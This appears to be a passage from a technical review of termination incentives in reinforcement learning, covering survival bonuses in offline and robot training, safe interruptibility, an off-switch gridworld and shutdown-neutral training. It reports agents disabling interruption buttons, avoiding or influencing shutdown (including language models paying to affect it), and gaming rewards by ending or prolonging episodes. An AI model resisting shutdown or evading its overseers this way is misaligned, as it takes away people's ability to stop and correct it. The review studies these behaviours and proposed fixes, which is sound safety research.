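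Deleting the falls changes the data as well as the reward, so Li and colleagues ran a control in which they deleted the falls but kept the true reward. These are the scores on walker2d's medium data:

| Algorithm | True reward, falls kept | True reward, falls deleted | Zero reward, falls deleted |
|---|---|---|---|
| ATAC | 87 | 86 | 77 |
| PSPI | 88 | 85 | 71 |
| IQL | 78 | 39 | 63 |
| CQL | 81 | 2 | 2 |

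Deleting the falls made little difference to ATAC and PSPI on this dataset or on most others. The hopper's random data were an exception. With the true reward, the deletion raised ATAC's score there from 6 to 19 and its average episode length from 79 steps to 567, so much of the apparent benefit of the wrong rewards on that dataset came from the deletion.

CQL failed on nearly all the walker2d datasets when it trained on wrong rewards, but it failed just as badly with the true reward once the falls were deleted, which suggests that the wrong rewards were not the cause. Li and colleagues think that CQL's value estimates may become unstable without terminal states. On halfcheetah's medium-expert data, which have no falls to delete, CQL scored 75 with the true reward and 81 with zero reward. Its score dropped to 42 with the negated reward, but the scores of ATAC and PSPI also dropped.

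The decision transformer's performance hardly depended on the reward. On walker2d's medium data, it scored 77 with the true reward and 76 with each of the wrong ones. It has no pessimism and isn't designed to maximise its return, so insensitivity to the reward is not in itself evidence of a survival instinct.

Li and colleagues report no runs that combined negated rewards with a dataset that still included falls. Such runs would separate the two effects most directly. If their account is right, even a hopper trained with a pessimistic algorithm should learn to fall under those conditions.

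### Tasks that the agent has to finish

The same method can make an agent finish a task, which a survival bonus discourages. Li and colleagues tested this on 15 robot-arm tasks from the Meta-World benchmark, such as opening a door or inserting a peg. Each dataset had 10 recordings of a scripted controller and 100 of the same controller with noise added to its movements. Successful recordings ended in a terminal state, and failed ones timed out after 500 steps.

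The true reward was scaled to lie between −1 and 0, so the negated and random rewards were never negative. Failed recordings were longer, so under these two rewards they usually had much higher returns than successful ones. Under similar rewards, the online agents in Jena and colleagues' grid worlds almost never finished. But agents trained with ATAC inserted the peg in 92% of tests with the negated reward and 83% with the random one, compared with 82% for the true reward and 58% for copying the recordings.

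With random rewards averaging 0.5 and the experiments' discount factor of 0.998, 500 steps of failure are worth about 158. The agent will therefore prefer a quick success worth almost nothing only if it values whatever follows the time limit at less than about −430. ATAC's settings allowed value estimates as low as −1,000.

The results varied a lot between tasks. On the hand-insert task, ATAC succeeded 80% of the time with the true reward and 36% with a reward of zero. Copying often beat offline learning. For instance, it succeeded 88% of the time at opening a drawer, compared with 72% for ATAC with the true reward.

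Although the rewards were wrong, the agents also got information about the task from how the researchers changed the episode endings. In the hopper data, the researchers removed the endings that meant failure, and in the Meta-World data, they added terminal states that meant success. In the original Meta-World, success doesn't end the episode and every recording lasts 500 steps. Li and colleagues note that such data would generally have no positive bias. An earlier workshop version of their paper, *Survival Instinct in Offline Reinforcement Learning and Implicit Human Bias in Data* (2023), more explicitly attributes this information to people, calling it a human bias.

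### Safer agents from filtered data

If an agent tends to stay within its data, one way to make it safer is to delete the unsafe steps from that data. Li and colleagues tried this on 16 datasets from an offline safety benchmark, in which a simulated point robot or car has to press buttons, push objects, reach goals or drive in circles while avoiding hazards. They removed every step that had a safety cost, then ran ATAC and PSPI, neither of which has a special mechanism for safety, on the remaining data with the true reward.

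The benchmark counts an agent as safe if its scaled cost is at most 1. ATAC was safe on 9 of the 16 datasets and PSPI on 6. The best specialised algorithm for each dataset, which could use all the data and knew the cost limit, was safe on 7. On the circle tasks, costs were well above the limit, between 2.4 and 6.0. On the car's button tasks, ATAC's reward was slightly negative, so it was not doing anything useful there. Each result comes from three training runs, and Li and colleagues describe them as preliminary.

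In such cases, the theory guarantees safety only if some policy can stay within the filtered data indefinitely and avoid the hazards, and deleting the unsafe steps may leave no such policy. Li and colleagues suspect that safe behaviour is hard to learn from the circle datasets, since the specialised algorithms struggled on them too.

They see a possible benefit in fields such as medicine, where collecting examples of failure would be unethical, since an agent might learn to avoid harm without any recordings of it. They also warn that when the bias in a dataset conflicts with what the user wants, even the right reward would not produce the right behaviour. For example, a pessimistic agent may reproduce a racial or gender bias in the recordings. Changing the reward labels will not easily correct this, because the insensitivity to reward that protects a hopper from bad labels also limits the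 effect of better ones.

### Benchmarks that hardly need a reward

Shin, Dragan and Brown (2023), in *Benchmarks and Algorithms for Offline Preference-Based Reward Learning*, had noticed a similar effect while looking for tasks to test learned rewards on. They replaced every reward in a D4RL dataset with zero, or with the dataset's average reward, and trained agents with four offline algorithms. Their published table gives results for advantage-weighted regression (AWR), which copies recorded actions but gives more weight to those that led to higher returns. On the medium dataset for the hopper task, AWR scored 1,152 with the true reward, 1,193 with the average and 964 with zero.

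Rewards mattered much more in a maze where the recorded agent had travelled between random points. AWR scored 135 there with the true reward and no more than 35 with either replacement. The recordings show how to reach many places, but only the reward specifies which one to go to. Shin and colleagues conclude that random data and data from many tasks are best for testing learned rewards.

They attribute the results on expert data to imitation, and show that AWR with all rewards set to zero is exactly the same as copying. Li and colleagues' theory supports this for expert data and also offers an explanation for other datasets. But AWR's results on expert data are weak evidence for either account. On halfcheetah with the true reward, AWR earned only 468 from expert recordings, compared with 4,096 from medium ones. The similar results with the true and constant rewards on the expert recordings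 therefore show only that both agents did badly.

Shin and colleagues' table may also show an ordinary implicit survival bonus. On all five hopper datasets, the constant average reward did better than zero reward. If the software treated falls as terminations, a positive constant gives longer recordings a higher return, so AWR would copy them more. On halfcheetah, where every recording has the same length, the constant did better on three datasets and worse on two. With only three runs per result, this is far from conclusive, but it suggests that both effects can occur in the same benchmark.

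Later work mostly uses these findings to choose better tests. *Listwise Reward Estimation for Offline Preference-based Reinforcement Learning* (2024) trained agents on the same three wrong rewards that Li and colleagues used, because a dataset is unsuitable for testing learned rewards if agents trained on wrong rewards do well on it. *Adversarial Policy Optimization for Offline Preference-based Reinforcement Learning* (2025) then chose its Meta-World datasets from that work because agents can't learn the tasks from random or constant rewards. *From Reward-Free Representations to Preferences* (2026) avoids D4RL for its main tests, citing the survival instinct.

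*Subspace Inference Enables Efficient Active Reward Learning from Preferences* (2026) instead reports the score of an agent trained with all rewards set to zero next to its other results, so readers can see how much the reward contributed. These papers accept that a wrong reward can produce a good score. The evidence for Li and colleagues' explanation of why this happens still seems to come mainly from their own proofs and experiments.

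## Survival rewards in robot training and accidents in games

Most walking robots learn online, in simulation, from a hand-written reward. The people who write these rewards often use the survival incentive on purpose, and much of their work is making sure the reward doesn't encourage the robot to end episodes early instead.

### Paying a robot to stay up

*HuMBLE*, a 2026 method for training humanoids to walk like people, gives the robot 30 points at every time step. The robot can earn at most 10 more for following the operator's commands, five for moving at the right speed and five for turning at the right rate. Penalties for things like jerky movements and sliding feet reduce the total. An episode ends if the torso drops below half a metre, the feet collide, or a contact force gets too large (over 6,000 newtons on the Unitree G1, the smaller of the robots), so the 30 points discourage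 stomping as well as falling.

Without the constant, the early part of training could go badly wrong. In the first stage the robot imitates recordings of human motion, and for each quantity it has to match, such as its joint positions, it earns a multiple of

$$5\,e^{-x/10}-x^2,$$

where $x$ is the error, scaled by how much that quantity varies in the recording. A perfect match gives 5, an error of about 2 gives nothing, and an error of 4 gives about −13. A robot that has not yet learned the motion could lose points on most steps, and would then do best to end the episode quickly. The constant is there to keep the total positive.

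A constant of 30 is large, though. At $\gamma=0.99$, the value used in *HuMBLE*, a robot that stands still forever collects 3,000 from the constant alone, and following commands perfectly adds at most 1,000. If we ignore the penalties, walking earns more than standing only if its chance of ending the episode is below about 0.34% per step, or one ending every six seconds. In *Learning to Locomote*, a walker trained with a bonus of just 5 never took a step. *HuMBLE*'s robots presumably avoid this because they have already learned to walk by imitating people when they start training on commands. For a comparison policy that learned without human recordings, *HuMBLE* kept a survival constant but adjusted its size.

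The healthy reward of Gymnasium's walking robots does the same job on a smaller scale. It long had a bug, which the Farama Foundation's *Gymnasium MuJoCo v5 Environments* describes: the robot got the reward on every step, even a step on which it counted as fallen. With the default settings a fallen hopper's episode ends at once, so the bug was worth a single point per episode. Fixing it still made learning faster. (An untrained hopper falls after 20 steps or so, which makes one point less trivial than it sounds.)

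Ending the episode at a fall helps training even without an alive bonus. *Safe Exploration by Solving Early Terminated MDP* (2021) removed that bonus from the hopper, walker and humanoid tasks and trained two algorithms on each. Both learned to move only when a fall ended the episode. This may be partly because of the implicit survival bonus, since forward speed still earns positive reward and a fall cuts that off. *DeepMimic* (2018), which taught simulated characters to copy recorded movements, ended episodes at a fall and gave the character zero reward for the remaining time to discourage falling. According to the paper, this also helps because the early training data would otherwise consist mostly of characters "struggling on the ground in vain", and the network would use its capacity on those.

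Resets that an agent can't avoid isolate the second kind of benefit, because they give the agent no reason to prolong an episode. In *An Empirical Study of Deep Reinforcement Learning in Continuing Tasks*, Wan, Korenkevych and Zhu (2025) added random resets to tasks that previously had none, with a probability per step of between 1 in 10,000 and 1 in 100. On a swimming robot, SAC's margin over a random policy grew almost fifteenfold, largely because the resets stopped one of the robot's angles from drifting to increasingly unusual values. So when a termination rule speeds up learning, the survival incentive may explain only part of the improvement.

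### Keeping penalties from making failure attractive

Another way to protect a robot from termination bias is to penalize failure. In *Learning Quadruped Locomotion Using Differentiable Simulation* (2024), every term in a four-legged robot's reward is a penalty, and the robot loses a further 200 points if it falls or lifts its legs above its body. According to the paper, reinforcement learning can get stuck in a poor solution without this extra penalty. At $\gamma=0.99$, losing 200 points makes ending immediately worse than continuing forever as long as the ordinary penalties stay below about 2 per step. A robot that still moves very clumsily may exceed that limit.

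The `legged_gym` code for training walking robots has an option that avoids the problem differently. When the rewards and penalties for a step add up to less than zero, it replaces the total with zero. LeggedGym-Ex's *legged robot config*, the settings page of a framework derived from that code, lists the option, `only_positive_rewards`, as on by default. Some invented numbers show how clipping differs from adding a constant:

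| Behaviour | Original total | With 3 added | Clipped at zero |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stumbling badly | −3 | 0 | 0 |
| Stumbling a little | −0.5 | 2.5 | 0 |
| Walking well | 2 | 5 | 2 |

With the original totals, both bad and mild stumbling score below the zero that follows the end of an episode, so a robot that can't yet walk does best to fall. Adding 3 and clipping both remove this incentive. Adding 3 preserves the difference between bad and mild stumbling, but it also gives mild stumbling half the reward of good walking. Clipping gives all stumbling a reward of zero, so neither improvement nor further penalties change the robot's reward while its total before clipping stays below zero.

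### Enforcing limits by cutting off future reward

Designers also use the incentive to enforce limits that have little to do with falling, such as a maximum motor torque. Chane-Sane, Leziart and colleagues (2024), in *CaT* (short for "Constraints as Terminations"), calculate a termination probability for each step,

$$\delta=\max_i\; p_i^{\max}\,\min\!\left(\frac{c_i^+}{c_i^{\max}},\,1\right),$$

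where $c_i^+$ is the amount by which the robot exceeds limit $i$, $c_i^{\max}$ is a running estimate of the largest recent violation, and $p_i^{\max}$ is the highest probability that the designer allows for that limit. The learner then multiplies the reward for that step, and all later rewards, by $1-\delta$. The simulation itself carries on without a reset. The robot can keep moving and get back within its limits, but the learner counts less of what it earns.

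Even a small $\delta$ greatly reduces the return if it persists. With a reward of 1 point per step and $\gamma=0.99$, a robot that breaks a limit on every step, with $\delta=0.05$ each time, gets a return of about 16 instead of 100.

Chane-Sane and colleagues set $p_i^{\max}$ to 1 for knee and body collisions and for hard foot impacts. For most other limits they raised it from 0.05 to 0.25 during training, so that the robot could explore first and learn to respect the limits later. When they instead tried the simpler rule from *Safe Exploration by Solving Early Terminated MDP*, under which any violation cuts off all future reward, their four-legged robot's total reward was zero. An untrained robot breaks at least one of its more than 60 limits nearly all the time, and it can't learn to recover if every violation counts as final. With the graded version, averaged over four training runs on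 flat ground, the robot scored 683 and exceeded its torque limits 0.5% of the time, compared with 593 and 8% for an established method for learning under constraints. The researchers then put policies trained with their method on a real robot, which climbed stairs, a slope and a high platform.

The method assumes that rewards are never negative. If a step has a reward of −1, a $\delta$ of 0.25 changes it to −0.75 and shrinks every later negative reward as well, so the robot gains by breaking its limits. This is also termination bias, but it would be easy to miss because no episode visibly ends early.

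*Learning Safety-Constrained Whole-Body Loco-Manipulation for Lunar Surface Operations* (2026) applies the method to a four-legged robot with an arm, meant for work on the Moon. It states that unless $p_i^{\max}$ is 1, the limit is only a strong preference, and the best policy will usually break it whenever the extra reward exceeds the expected loss. If a robot's return is 100, a violation with $\delta=0.01$ lowers its expected return by about 1 point, so the violation is worthwhile if it earns more than that. Since $\delta$ depends only on the worst violation at each step, a robot that is already breaking one limit badly can also break others slightly with no added penalty.

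### When a fall leads to a reset

All of these devices depend on reward stopping, at least in part, after a failure. Wan and colleagues studied continuing versions of five simulated robot tasks, in which reward doesn't stop. A robot that falls or flips over loses 10 points and goes back to the start, and everything it earns from then on still counts. With $\gamma=0.99$, a hopper earning 4 points per step forfeits about 400 points of discounted future reward if it falls in the usual episodic task. In the continuing task, it loses 10 points plus whatever reward it misses while getting back up to speed.

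They trained agents on both versions and tested all of them for 10,000 steps on the continuing one. These are the averages for SAC over ten training runs:

| Robot | Reward per step, continuing training | Reward per step, episodic training | Resets, continuing training | Resets, episodic training |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| HalfCheetah | 13.1 | 8.6 | 0.3 | 6.7 |
| Ant | 7.2 | 4.8 | 2.6 | 1.1 |
| Hopper | 4.2 | 4.0 | 52 | 11 |
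| Humanoid | 8.0 | 6.2 | 164 | 1.4 |
| Walker2d | 5.8 | 5.0 | 91 | 24 |

In one striking case, the humanoid almost never fell when trained episodically, but when trained on the continuing task it fell about every 61 steps and earned 30% more reward. Wan and colleagues think the agents had learned aggressive movements whose extra reward outweighed the modest penalty for falling. They found a similar trend in six Atari games, where losing a life carried a 1-point penalty and play restarted after the last life. There were exceptions, including the walker trained with PPO, which fell seven times as often after continuing training and earned less.

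Raising the penalty for a reset from 1 to 100 usually made robots fall less. With the SAC algorithm, the humanoid's resets dropped from 215 to 2, while its reward per step, excluding penalties, stayed at 7.6. With TD3, resets dropped from 275 to 6 and the reward rose from 6.2 to 7.8. For the ant, the heavier penalty lowered this reward with three of the four algorithms, as one would expect if it made the robot more timid. In the other tasks, a high penalty often seems to have helped the robot learn a better gait. Wan and colleagues conclude that designers have to tune the reset penalty like any other training setting, even when they know the real cost of a fall.

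Adding 100 to every reward had a quite different effect. In a continuing task, the addition can't change which policy is best, because the steps after a reset receive it too. An alive bonus in such a task therefore gives almost no reason to avoid falling. In practice, the addition severely impaired learning in nearly every task, and with three of the four algorithms the humanoid ended up worse than a random policy. Subtracting 100 would have reversed a survival incentive, but it had much the same effect as adding 100, so such an incentive doesn't explain the poor results.

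The damage comes from the value estimates, since at $\gamma=0.99$ an extra 100 per step adds 10,000 to the value of every state. The network has to learn that offset separately for each state, and small errors in it can hide the differences that matter for choosing actions. Reward centering, which subtracts a running estimate of the average reward, removed the damage completely. A large alive bonus in ordinary episodic training may cause some of the same damage, though these experiments didn't test that.

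Wan and colleagues also tested tasks in which a fall no longer triggered a reset and the agent could request one at any time. A robot that can't get up should then request a reset, which is the reverse of a survival incentive. In many cases the agents did about as well as with automatic resets. But the humanoid did much worse with all four algorithms, probably because it now had to learn about the hopeless positions that automatic resets had kept it out of.

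### Accidents

Reports of accidents show that the incentive can arise unplanned and can lead an agent either to prolong an episode or to end it early. They don't show how often this happens, because researchers tend to mention a failure when it explains a change they made to the reward, and nobody counts the training runs where the problem never came up or where someone fixed it without writing it down.

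*Visualizing Movement Control Optimization Landscapes* (2019) plots how the total cost of balancing an inverted pendulum varies with the controller's settings. When leaving the permitted region ended the episode, a false optimum appeared, at which the controller drove the pendulum out of bounds and so stopped accumulating costs. The same rule made the problem easier to solve when the controller received rewards instead of costs. Unintended behavior can also prolong episodes, as when the hopper trained by Pardo, Tavakoli and colleagues learned to stand in place and collect its alive bonus.

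Fixed-length episodes also produce unintended behaviour. In *Advanced Skills by Learning Locomotion and Local Navigation End-to-End* (2022), a legged robot has to reach a target and earns its main reward only at the end of the episode. Walking incurs penalties, so the policy learned to wait until the last moment and then run. The researchers also had to guard against policies that jumped or leaned towards the target just before time ran out, much as Pardo and colleagues' diving hopper did. A real robot would crash after such a move because it isn't reset when time runs out.

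## Experiments in which agents can be interrupted

Falls and time limits end an episode according to a fixed rule, but a person with a stop button decides when to press it. An agent may be able to influence that decision or interfere with the button. Some researchers try to keep interruptions from affecting what an agent learns, while others want the agent to learn from them, since people usually stop a machine for a reason.

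### Learning as though nobody will interrupt again

*Safely Interruptible Agents* (Orseau and Armstrong, 2016) describes a warehouse robot that earns 0.6 for sorting a box indoors and 1 for carrying a box in from outside, because the outdoor job matters more. But half the time it rains, and a person has to shut the robot down and carry it inside, which earns it nothing. An attempt to carry a box is therefore worth at most 0.5 on average, so interruptions meant only to keep the robot dry shift its incentives toward staying indoors.

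Their solution starts with how the interruption works. It overrides the agent's action and leaves the environment's rules alone. A function $I(s)$ gives the chance that a state calls for an interruption, $\theta$ is the probability that the agent then obeys, and $\pi^{\text{INT}}$ is the policy it has to follow while interrupted. An agent whose own policy is $\pi$ therefore acts according to

$$\text{INT}_\theta(\pi)(a\mid s)=\theta I(s)\,\pi^{\text{INT}}(a\mid s)+\big(1-\theta I(s)\big)\,\pi(a\mid s).$$

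*Quantifying stability of non-power-seeking in artificial agents* (2024) describes the key to this approach as treating the intervention as internal to the agent.

The policy $\pi$ is safely interruptible if, for any choice of $I$ and $\pi^{\text{INT}}$, there is a schedule that raises $\theta$ to 1 while $\pi$ still becomes optimal for a world without further interruptions. Interruptions may slow learning, but in the long run they do not bias what the agent would do by itself.

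Whether an algorithm meets this definition depends largely on its learning target. Q-learning does, under conditions described below, and its close relative Sarsa does not. Their targets are

$$y_{\text{Q-learning}}=r+\gamma\max_{a'}Q(s',a'),\qquad y_{\text{Sarsa}}=r+\gamma\,Q(s',a_{\text{next}}),$$

where $a_{\text{next}}$ is the action that the agent really takes next, including any action that an interruption forces on it.

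Orseau and Armstrong show the difference in a world with two states and a discount factor of 0.5. The agent can stay in the first state and earn 0.9 per step, for a discounted total of 1.8, or move to the second state and earn 1 per step, for a total of 2. In the second state, however, an interruption can force it to take an action that earns 0.

Suppose this happens half the time. The best action in the second state is worth 2, so Q-learning's target for moving there is $1+0.5\times2=2$, whatever the agent is forced to do there. This is still more than the 1.8 for staying. The forced action is worth at most 1 (no reward now, then 2 discounted by half), so under Sarsa the next action is worth at most 1.5 on average, and moving is worth at most 1.75. Sarsa therefore learns to stay in the first state, where nobody interrupts it.

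Sarsa's estimate is arguably more realistic, because it predicts the reward the agent will actually get. Q-learning estimates the value of a policy the agent can't always follow, which is why interruptions don't affect its estimate.

The proposed fix for Sarsa is a small change to the learning target. When an interruption forces an action, the robot still carries it out, but the learner draws another action from its own policy and uses that one in the target.

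The update rule in REINFORCE, a policy-gradient method, has no next action to replace. If interruptions reduce the reward after an agent enters a corridor, the actions that led into it get smaller updates. Orseau and Armstrong leave open whether such methods can easily be made safely interruptible.

### Conditions on exploration

Q-learning's guarantee requires the agent to keep trying every action in every state. If an interruption always succeeded at the door of some room, the agent could never learn what was inside. Orseau and Armstrong therefore let interruptions fail sometimes, and make failures rarer over time. One of their schedules, for a state that the agent has visited $n$ times, is

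$$\varepsilon=\frac{c}{\sqrt n},\qquad \theta=1-\frac{c'}{\sqrt n},$$

where $\varepsilon$ is the probability of a random action and $c$ and $c'$ are constants between 0 and 1. With $m$ actions to choose from, the chance that the agent escapes interruption and tries a particular one at random is at least $cc'/(mn)$. The sum $1+\tfrac12+\tfrac13+\dots$ has no limit, so the agent goes on trying every action forever, though less and less often. If both factors shrank as $1/n$, the chances would add up to a finite number, and the agent might never try some action again.

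With $c'=1$, the stop button still has a one in ten chance of failing on the hundredth visit to a state, and a one in a hundred chance on the ten-thousandth. But the schedule covers the worst case, in which someone tries to interrupt the agent at every step. With rarer interruptions, $\theta$ could presumably rise faster.

The proofs for Q-learning and the repaired Sarsa also assume that the agent can reach any state from any other, which excludes permanent shutdown. (A weaker result, about average performance over time, covers an idealised agent in any deterministic computable world.) The guarantee also no longer holds if the software records interruptions as terminations.

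An agent that acts as though nobody will stop it also has no reason to prepare for a stop. Orseau and Armstrong give the example of a robot that staff switch off at two every morning and that should leave its work in good order first. They suspect getting an agent to prepare for scheduled stops needs a completely different solution.

Interruptions create another problem when several agents learn together. *Dynamic Safe Interruptibility for Decentralized Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* (El Mhamdi, Guerraoui and colleagues, 2017) illustrates it with two self-driving cars on a narrow road. Adam, in the front car, often takes over and brakes, which slows both cars. He doesn't dare to brake when Bob's car is close behind, so Bob's car learns to tailgate. A safely interruptible algorithm in each car would not prevent this, because Bob's car is learning from Adam's interruptions. For agents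 that observe only their own actions, the paper's remedy is to delete the experience gathered during interruptions, provided that the agents can detect them.

### The off-switch gridworld

*AI Safety Gridworlds* (Leike, Martic and colleagues, 2017) tested the theory on agents with neural networks. The agent has to cross a small warehouse to reach a goal worth +50, and it loses 1 point per step. The direct route passes through a narrow corridor with an interruption cell. When the agent enters that cell, there is a 50% chance that it must stay there until the episode ends at step 100, still losing 1 point per step. The agent can disable the interruption by stepping on a button elsewhere in the warehouse, but this makes the route longer.

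If the direct route takes $d$ steps and the detour adds $k$, the expected returns without discounting are

$$\text{direct: }\tfrac12(50-d)+\tfrac12(-100)=-25-\tfrac d2,\qquad \text{with the button: }50-d-k.$$

If, for example, the direct route takes 8 steps and the detour adds 4, the direct route is worth −29 and the route over the button is worth 38. Pressing the button would be worthwhile even if the detour added 70 steps.

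This apparent self-preservation does not come from a survival bonus, because every ordinary step has a negative reward. An agent that gets stuck loses the 50 points at the goal and incurs 92 more step penalties than an agent that walks straight through. Since the chance of interruption is 50%, the expected loss is 25 points from the missed goal and 46 from the extra steps. An interrupted episode lasts 100 steps, compared with 12 when the agent presses the button, so disabling the interruption shortens the episode on average.

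If the interruption ended the episode immediately, after four steps, the direct route would be worth 19, still less than the 38 for pressing the button. The lost goal alone would therefore be enough to make pressing the button the better choice. If there were also no goal, the agent would do best to enter the corridor for the chance of being interrupted.

Leike and colleagues trained A2C, an on-policy policy-gradient method, and Rainbow, an off-policy extension of DQN, for a million steps each. A2C learned to press the button, but Rainbow did not, as the theory predicts for an off-policy method.

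The researchers ran each algorithm 20 times with different random seeds and dropped the worst-performing quarter, mainly because A2C's training sometimes collapsed. The results therefore show what the more successful runs learned, and don't reliably indicate how often a randomly chosen run would end this way.

Rainbow's result also depended on which move the software stored in the replay buffer. When the agent tries to move left out of the interruption cell, the interruption makes it move up instead, into a wall. Rainbow learns that moving left often fails if the buffer records the intended move, but if it records the actual move, Rainbow correctly learns only that moving up leads nowhere. Leike and colleagues had to change their code to record the actual move. They had also switched off a standard part of Rainbow that adds up rewards over several steps, because it makes the learning partly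 on-policy.

Another of their gridworlds shows that an algorithm which disregards forced actions can also disregard a real handicap. On its way to a gold coin worth 50 points, an agent can drink a flask of whisky for 5 extra points, after which 90% of its moves are random. Rainbow drank the whisky because it estimated future rewards as if it would follow the best policy afterwards. When the researchers gave it Sarsa's learning target, it learned to avoid the whisky.

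### Learning from being stopped

Safe interruptibility discards whatever a stop might tell the agent about the overseer's wishes. Tennenholtz and colleagues set out to use that information. In their model, each action in each state has a cost to the observer that the agent can't see. The costs add up, and the probability that the observer stops the agent at step $h$ is

$$\rho\!\left(\sum_{t=1}^{h}c(s_t,a_t)-b\right),\qquad \rho(x)=\frac{1}{1+e^{-x}},$$

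where $b$ sets the observer's patience. Suppose $b$ is 5. An agent with no accumulated cost then has a 0.7% chance of a stop at each step, or about one stop in 149 steps. With an accumulated cost of 3, the chance is 12%, or about one in 8.

Rewards in this model are never negative, and rewards after a stop count as zero. This creates an implicit survival bonus, which the method uses to teach the agent what the observer dislikes.

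TermPG trains three networks to predict stops from the agent's recent behaviour. The networks also train on steps without a stop, which makes the costs easier to learn. The policy receives the estimated accumulated cost as an extra input, and TermPG uses the predicted chance of not being stopped as the discount factor. When the three networks disagree, TermPG uses the lowest cost estimate, so that the agent doesn't give up too early on behaviour it has hardly tried.

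The main test was a driving game on an endless five-lane road, with rewards for overtaking. In one version, a simulated passenger disliked the coins lying on the road, and the agent could learn this only from being stopped. For the other version, five people reviewed recordings of driving and stopped them wherever they judged there was "continual discomfort". A model trained on 512 of these stops then served as the passenger. The scores are average rewards over five training runs, excluding any penalties.

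| Method | Coins | Human stops |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary policy gradient | 5.3 | 4.9 |
| Ordinary, with a fixed penalty for each stop | 5.9 | 7.4 |
| TermPG | 8.7 | 8.3 |
| TermPG, with a penalty for estimated cost | 6.0 | 11.8 |

The paper reports that TermPG doubled the reward of the best ordinary method on the coin task, but TermPG's 8.7 is about one and a half times the other method's 5.9. Without the adjusted discount factor, the score with human stops fell from 8.3 to 5.9. These scores measure overtaking before a stop, so they are only indirect evidence of whether the ride was comfortable.

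The fixed penalty is the simplest way to teach an agent to avoid intervention. Here it helped more with the human stops than with the coins.

Tennenholtz and colleagues argue that avoiding termination and earning reward are aligned goals, because an agent that lasts longer can collect more reward. They also warn that an agent may learn incorrect or biased preferences from terminations, and that people could use terminations to mislead it on purpose. They urge caution in applications that affect humans.

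### Satisfying the overseer or getting around them

In the driving game, the car can reduce its chance of being stopped only by driving differently, not by locking the passenger out of the controls. The claim that the two goals are aligned depends on this restriction.

Suppose that a car earns 1 point per step by driving normally, with a 1% risk at each step that the passenger stops it. At $\gamma=0.99$, normal driving is worth about 50 points. Gentler driving earns only 0.8 per step, but the passenger never objects, so it is worth 80. The car can also disable the stop button for a one-off penalty of 5 points and then drive normally indefinitely, which is worth 95.

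The same learning rule favours gentle driving, which the passenger wants, when the car can't reach the button, and disabling the button when it can. A bigger penalty for each stop wouldn't help, because it would lower the value of normal driving with a working button without changing the 80 or the 95.

Protecting the button isn't sufficient either. Bob's car didn't touch Adam's controls but still kept him from braking. Some of Pronovost and colleagues' lunar landers avoided being stopped by staying away from the ground instead of doing their job. An agent that avoids termination will do what the overseer wants only if the overseer stops the behaviour that should be stopped, the agent can't affect the overseer's judgement or equipment, and it can't avoid the situations that the overseer checks.

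Stops can teach the agent something only if they affect its return or some other part of its training, and then the agent may gain by preventing them. Better engineering may not remove this conflict. A designer could perhaps use one signal for corrections and another for emergency stops that does not affect learning, but this would work only if people used the signals consistently and the agent could not interfere with the corrections.

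### Training an agent to be neutral about length

Thornley, Roman and colleagues (2024), in *Towards shutdownable agents via stochastic choice*, try to design a reward that gives agents no incentive to prolong an episode. They object that safe interruptibility doesn't work with policy-gradient methods, although Leike and colleagues had written that a simple modification is sometimes enough. They add that safe interruptibility ensures only that training never rewards an agent for avoiding shutdown, and that the agent might still resist shutdown in situations it hasn't met before.

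In one example gridworld, a run lasts four steps, but an agent that steps on a "shutdown-delay button" gets four more. The coins are worth 1, 2 and 3, and the most valuable one the agent can reach is worth 2 in a short run and 3 in a long run. An agent rewarded only for the value of its coins should therefore press the button every time, even though the extra steps carry no reward of their own.

The alternative reward groups runs in the same grid into a series. In the $i$th run of the series, a coin of value $c$ earns

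$$\lambda^{\,N-(i-1)/k}\;\frac{c}{m}.$$

Here $m$ is the most the agent could have collected in a run of the length it chose, $k$ is the number of possible lengths, $N$ is how many times it has already chosen this length in the series, and $\lambda$ is a constant between 0 and 1. Dividing by $m$ makes the best short run worth as much as the best long one. The factor in front reduces the reward for lengths the agent has chosen often.

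In a series of two runs with $\lambda=0.9$, an agent that always gets the best coin for the length it chooses earns 1 in the first run. In the second, it earns $0.9^{1/2}\approx0.95$ if it chooses the same length again and $0.9^{-1/2}\approx1.05$ if it chooses the other. It therefore earns 1.95 in total if it always presses the button, and 2.00 on average if it presses the button half the time. Strict alternation would earn 2.05, but the agent can't tell which run it is in, so it does best by choosing at random. Thornley and colleagues prove that for any series of more than one run, every optimal policy chooses each length with equal probability and collects as much as possible within each.

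They measure the two properties separately. Neutrality is the entropy of the agent's choice of length, and usefulness is the average share of the available coins that it collects, given that choice:

$$\text{neutrality}=-\sum_l P(l)\log_2P(l),\qquad \text{usefulness}=\sum_l P(l)\,\frac{\mathbb E[C\mid l]}{\max\mathbb E[C\mid l]},$$

where $P(l)$ is the probability of a run of length $l$ and $C$ is the discounted value of the coins collected. In the example grid, an agent that always presses the button has a neutrality of 0, one that presses it 90% of the time has about 0.47, and one that presses it half the time has the maximum of 1. All three can be fully useful by this definition.

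Thornley and colleagues trained agents with a table-based version of REINFORCE in this grid and eight others. With the new reward, the agents learned to be useful and neutral. They needed few more runs to learn to collect coins effectively than agents trained on a conventional reward.

Thornley and colleagues count pressing a shutdown-delay button half the time as success, and they argue that such an agent would not resist a real shutdown. In the grid, the agent chooses between runs of known length, but outside it any action leads to a range of possible lengths with various probabilities. They argue that, under further conditions they consider plausible, an agent without preferences between lengths would never sacrifice anything to make one length more likely than another. Resisting shutdown normally requires some sacrifice, so they conclude that the agent would not resist. They consider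 never pressing the button a worse result, since an agent that prefers short runs might misbehave to get itself shut down.

The first experiments did not test the theoretical argument that agents trained to choose randomly in a grid will, in the wider world, refuse to pay to influence when they are shut down. *Towards Shutdownable Agents* (Cullen, Garland and colleagues, 2026) extended the work to neural-network agents and language models. Cullen and colleagues report that, on test grids, agents trained with the new reward scored 11% higher on usefulness than those trained with a conventional reward when using PPO, and 18% higher when using A2C. In an unfamiliar task where the language models could pay to influence when shutdown occurred, the average probability of doing so fell from 0.62 to 0.30 for a Qwen model and from 0.42 to 0.23 for a Llama model.

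The researchers' online post, also called *Towards shutdownable agents*, reports a more modest result for four language models. The share of answers that influenced shutdown was 5 to 20 percentage points lower than in models trained on a conventional reward, and 17 to 27 points lower in a follow-up test where influencing shutdown brought little gain. The training seems to carry over only partly to a new task, since a fully neutral agent would never give anything up to influence shutdown.

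### What neutrality costs

Thorstad (2026), in *Revisiting the shutdown problem*, argues that this training gives up too much performance. Longer runs are often better because the agent can do more good in them, but a neutral agent disregards this. In the example grid, an agent that always presses the button collects coins worth 3 points, and one that presses it half the time averages 2.5. If the best coin in the long run were worth 100, the averages would be 100 and 51. The usefulness measure misses this loss because it compares each run only with other runs of the same length.

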